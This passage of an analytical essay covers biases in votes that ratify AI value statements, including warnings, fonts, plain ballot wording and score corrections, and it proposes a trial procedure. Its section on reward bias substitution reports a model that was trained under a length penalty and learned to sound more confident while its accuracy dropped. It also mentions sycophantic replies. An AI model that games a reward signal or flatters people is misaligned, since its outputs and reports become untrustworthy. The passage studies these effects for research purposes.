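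This doesn't rule out that warnings reduce influence. The two sycophancy warnings lowered people's sense of being in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, with 95 per cent intervals extending to reductions of 0.19 and 0.20. Ibrahim and colleagues had chosen 0.15 in advance as the smallest effect of interest, so their results are compatible with a benefit of that size. The effects on trust weren't much larger. Any protection is probably small, though, and a banner could make people feel safer than they are.

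Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found a clearer benefit. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, a chatbot tried to change people's minds about housing policy or one of 15 other political questions. Some participants first read a short notice that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. The notice cut the change in attitudes by 48 per cent, or about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which side the chatbot would take made no detectable further difference.

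The two results may differ because Orchinik and Rand's chatbot argued against people's existing views, except when those views started near the middle. The notice therefore gave people a reason to keep an opinion they already held, whereas someone who discounts a sycophantic chatbot has to give up a pleasant conclusion. A value statement that praises its ratifiers is more like the sycophantic chatbot, so a warning may do little to counter its effect.

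A warning can also make people suspicious of good drafts. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 7,286 people in which training against emotional manipulation helped people recognize it. The training did not help them tell true claims from false ones unless it came with a reminder to think about accuracy. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether their notice weakened bad arguments more than good ones. If a warning lowers approval of every draft by the same amount, the best draft is no more likely to win.

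### Judging content at first sight

Warnings seem to reduce the effect of repetition on belief only if they come early. In *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True*, Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020) told some people that half of the trivia claims they were about to read were false. Across three experiments, repetition raised belief more than twice as much among people who had not received this warning. In one experiment, the warning still reduced the effect three to six days later. A warning given just before people made their final judgements made no detectable difference.

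However, a meta-analysis of the wider literature by Ye and colleagues found that such warnings made no reliable difference. They suggest that many of the studies had also asked people to judge each claim when they first saw it, so a warning would add little.

Asking for that first judgement has stronger support. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* suggests this works because people store a "true" or "false" tag with each claim and can consult it later. Calvillo and Smelter (2020), in *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, found that the method also reduced the effect of repetition for news headlines.

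Asking people to judge a claim's truth at first reading helps only when they know the relevant facts. In *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth*, Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh had 68 students rate claims for either interest or truth, then rate the truth of the same claims and new ones from 1 to 6. A quiz at the end tested which facts each student knew. The table gives the average truth ratings of false claims.

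| First task | Student's knowledge | New claims | Repeated claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate interest | Knew the fact | 2.66 | 2.95 |
| Rate interest | Did not know it | 3.93 | 4.07 |
| Rate truth | Knew the fact | 2.44 | 2.32 |
| Rate truth | Did not know it | 3.87 | 4.02 |

Judging truth first removed the effect of repetition for claims that students could have refuted, but did not reduce it for other claims. In another experiment, this benefit lasted two days.

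Ratifiers have no answer in memory to whether an AI system should keep its promises, but they may have firm views about particular cases. Before anyone sees a draft, organizers could ask them whether a system should break a promise to prevent an injury, and whether the company that runs it should be able to cancel the promise. Ratifiers could then compare the draft with their own answers. Like marking statements as opinions, this comparison has to happen before they have absorbed the text. The experiments measured belief in facts, so it's uncertain whether the method would protect votes on values.

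### Hard-to-read type

If people are careless when text is easy to read, making it harder to read might make them more careful. *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* (Song and Schwarz, 2008) tested this with the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Students were told to write "can't say" if a question was faulty, then read the question in either black Arial or grey Brush Script. They also answered an ordinary question about which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives. A second experiment asked what swallowed Joshua, although the biblical character was Jonah.

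| Question | Correct in easy font | Correct in hard font |
|---|---|---|
| Moses (32 students) | 6% | 40% |
| Switzerland (same students) | 88% | 53% |
| Joshua (60 students) | 23% | 40% |
| Switzerland (same students) | 63% | 50% |

The hard font helped students catch the faulty question but made them less likely to answer the ordinary one correctly. In the first experiment, students averaged 47 per cent correct across the two questions with either font. The differences in the second experiment were smaller, and those in the table were not statistically significant. Song and Schwarz conclude that a hard font makes people less willing to trust their first answer, which helps only if that answer is wrong. Based on the first experiment's figures, a hard font would do more harm than good if fewer than about half of the clauses in a value statement contained a trap.

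Even the benefit of a hard-to-read font is uncertain. Allen, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of Fluency and the detection of misleading questions*, repeated the Moses experiment online with 52 people. Of those who knew the story, 92 per cent fell for the question in the easy-to-read font and 69 per cent in the hard one. They report p = 0.04, but an exact test, which suits such small groups better, gives about 0.08.

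Hard-to-read fonts have not improved reasoning in larger tests. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, pooled a famous positive result with 16 attempts to replicate it and found no benefit. The original experiment had 40 participants, while the pooled data covered more than 7,000, who averaged 1.43 correct answers out of 3 in the easy font and 1.42 in the hard one (The Learning Scientists, *The Elusive Effect of Font Disfluency on Problem Solving*, 2016).

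Slowing people down could even increase the effect of repetition. Ye and colleagues found a larger effect in studies that first showed each claim for more than five seconds (0.48) than in those that showed it more briefly (0.39), though the difference did not hold in all of their checks.

Directing readers' attention to the important words may help more. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* reports that people in Erickson and Mattson's original experiments gave the Moses-type answer 52.3 per cent of the time, even though they had been told that some questions might be faulty. This fell to 26.5 per cent when people had to say whether "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark" was true. The new version changed both the task and the position of the name, so either could explain the improvement. Still, a drafter could easily apply the idea to the worse promise rule by opening with the loophole: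 "The company that runs an AI system may cancel any promise the system makes to users."

### Rules for the text

In *Ballot questions are hard to understand*, the Center for Civic Design, which studies how voters use ballots, recommends word limits, a "yes" that always means change, and a description of the practical outcome instead of the legal mechanism. It also recommends ending double negatives, such as the one in a 2021 Texas measure that asked voters to prohibit the state from prohibiting religious services.

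The Center's *What we know about writing ballot questions that give voters confidence* says that people vote faster and more accurately when questions use plain language. It also recommends stating what each choice would do. For a Maryland amendment full of legal terms, it suggests adding that a vote in favour creates a right to reproductive liberty and that a vote against leaves the law unchanged.

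A legislature can't enforce clarity by setting a maximum reading grade. The Center found it "too easy to game the scoring systems without increasing clarity" and recommends the scores only as a guide for reviewers. For example, the worse promise rule, "An AI system should keep its promises to users unless the company that runs it says otherwise", scores about 9.8 on the Flesch-Kincaid formula. "An AI system should keep its promises to users. Unless the firm says no." scores 4.0 but is harder to understand, because readers can't tell which firm is meant or what it is saying no to.

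Word limits prevent padding, but they leave the drafter to decide what to cut. A drafter shortening the better promise rule could drop the duty to explain a broken promise, which would make the rule worse. The Center accepts that limits should depend on the subject, since a question about taxes may need to include what the money will pay for.

When several drafts compete, organizers could have one editor or AI system rewrite them all in the same style and at a similar length, so that style would have little influence on which draft won. This wouldn't help if ratifiers had only one draft to consider, because a style that pleased them would still raise its approval. The editor could also change a commitment by accident, so the original drafters would have to check the result.

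Organizers could also give the writing to someone with no stake in the outcome, though the disputes over California's ballot titles show how hard neutrality is to guarantee. An AI system could be a candidate because it gains nothing from a particular policy, but one trained to win approval will tend to make any policy it describes sound appealing.

Research on ballots gives some support for plain language, but no one seems to have directly tested whether matched rewrites or neutral drafters lead people to choose better statements of values.

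### Subtracting a feature from approval

Organizers can leave the text alone and adjust the score, as Chatbot Arena does for length and formatting. Suppose that among past value statements, each extra 100 words went with 5 more percentage points of approval. To compare new drafts as if each had 200 words, an organizer could calculate

adjusted approval = approval − 5 × (words − 200) / 100

| Draft | Words | Approval | Adjusted approval |
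|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 62% | 64.5% |
| B | 250 | 66% | 63.5% |

B won the vote, but A wins after the adjustment. The adjustment is right only if length has no legitimate link with quality. Suppose 3 of the 5 points arose because longer statements covered more of the cases that ratifiers cared about. Then only 2 points are bias, and subtracting them gives A 63 per cent and B 65, so the full adjustment would have rejected the better draft.

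A correction like this can make approval a worse guide to quality. In the earlier model of human drafts, an author's care improves both quality and polish. If approval equals quality plus half the polish, it rises by 1 point for each point of polish, because polish adds half a point directly and predicts another half point of quality. If an organizer subtracts the full point for each point of polish, the correlation between the score and quality falls from 0.94 to 0.87.

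A matched comparison avoids this mistake. If an experimenter polished drafts without changing their commitments and found that polish raised every draft's approval by half a point, subtracting that half point from the polished drafts' scores would leave a perfect measure of quality. But the effects of real features vary from text to text. Praise might raise approval of a rule about honesty and lower approval of a rule about surveillance, so one average correction would be wrong for both.

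### How a correction can shift the bias

Even an accurate correction can fail once a system trains on the corrected score. Lamparth and colleagues call this failure reward bias substitution. It happens in four steps:

1. Developers take a fixed collection of answers and estimate how much a reward model's score rises with length, confidence and other features.
2. They subtract the part due to length. Within that collection, the corrected score no longer rises with length, but it depends on confidence as much as before.
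3. They train a system on the corrected score. Writing more no longer pays, but sounding sure still does, so the system learns to sound surer. Shortening an answer also tends to remove expressions of doubt, which many reward models already penalize.
4. The trained system now writes answers unlike those in the collection. If the developers check their correction on the old answers, the bias towards length is still gone, and they conclude that the correction worked.

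When organizers stop rewarding polish, a drafter may put more effort into flattery as well as quality. This happens in the earlier example of a drafter with limited effort if the drafter can also use praise, which wins as much approval as polish and takes as much effort. With 0.625 units of effort, the drafter chooses 0.25 units of quality and 1 unit each of polish and praise. If the organizers stop rewarding polish, the drafter puts the freed effort into quality and praise, which both rise by 29 per cent. The new draft is somewhat better and considerably more flattering, but an organizer who measured only polish would notice neither change.

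Lamparth and colleagues observed substitution in a small language model. They trained it four times with no length penalty and four times with each of two penalty sizes. Under the larger penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. None of these changes occurred without the penalty.

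Accuracy may have fallen because the need to be brief made the model leave out reasoning or details that helped it answer, rather than because it shifted towards confidence. The rise in confidence is better evidence of substitution, since the penalty did not directly reward confidence.

A length penalty could also favour sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies by eight models to people Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. But the penalty did not reliably change sycophancy in the training experiment.

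The researchers also prove that no test confined to the original collection can tell a successful correction from one that shifted the bias or removed too much, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. Developers must also compare what systems write after training on the original scores and after training on the corrected ones, and measure other features as well as length. None of the 30 published methods that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with this evidence. Even a full check would cover only the features its designers thought to measure.

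### A procedure for a ratification vote

A project could combine several of these remedies in a trial with a random sample of ratifiers before the binding vote:

1. The drafters list the proposal's commitments in plain sentences. Several writers turn the list into different versions, including a plain one, a long one, a confident one and a flattering one. Independent checkers apply each version to a set of cases to confirm that all of them require the same conduct.
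2. The organizers assign each ratifier at random to one version. They give some ratifiers a deliberately worse proposal, written in the same styles.
3. Ratifiers say what their text requires in several cases, such as whether a company may cancel a promise without telling the user. Then they vote.
4. A month later, they read the relevant facts and the strongest objections, and vote again. Some new ratifiers, who have never seen the proposal, read the same material and vote with them.

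| Failure | Sign of it in the trial |
|---|---|
| Length, tone or praise wins votes | Approval differs between versions with the same commitments |
| Ratifiers misunderstand the text | They give wrong answers about the cases |
| Style hides a bad commitment | A style helps the worse proposal more than the better one |
| Support does not survive information | Approval falls in the second vote |
| Familiarity wins votes | Returning ratifiers approve more often than new ones |

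The new ratifiers are necessary because the first vote makes the proposal familiar to the original voters. In the studies that Ye and colleagues collected, repeating a statement still raised its truth ratings by an average of 0.25 standard deviations after more than a week.

The trial needs 400 ratifiers for each version to have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points between two versions, and it would still miss most smaller differences. The main comparison should include everyone, even those who misunderstood the version they read. People who understand a clumsy version are probably more careful readers than those who understand a plain one, so comparing only the people who understood would undo the random assignment.

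Before the trial starts, the organizers should decide how they will choose the text for the binding vote. If they choose the version with the most approval, the trial becomes a way to find the most persuasive style. They could instead choose the version that ratifiers understand best.

The procedure cannot detect a bias that all the versions share. Approval of a version can be written as

approval = quality + shared bias + effect of that version

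Subtracting one version's approval from another's measures only the effect of their difference in style, because quality and any shared bias cancel out. If every version gets 60 per cent approval, the proposal may deserve 60 per cent, or it may deserve 45 and gain 15 points from something the versions share. For example, one AI system might have written them all in fluent prose that people associate with expertise. Or they might all use a reassuring phrase such as "serious harm", which ratifiers interpret in different ways, or all leave out privacy.

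If the worse proposal also wins 60 per cent, the organizers know that a majority in this setting is weak evidence of quality. But this comparison can't reveal a flaw that only the better proposal has. To look for omissions, the organizers could ask ratifiers what a statement should cover before showing them one, and have critics of the proposal write one of the versions. The second vote may expose a shared bias too, if the system that drafted the proposal doesn't also choose the facts and objections.
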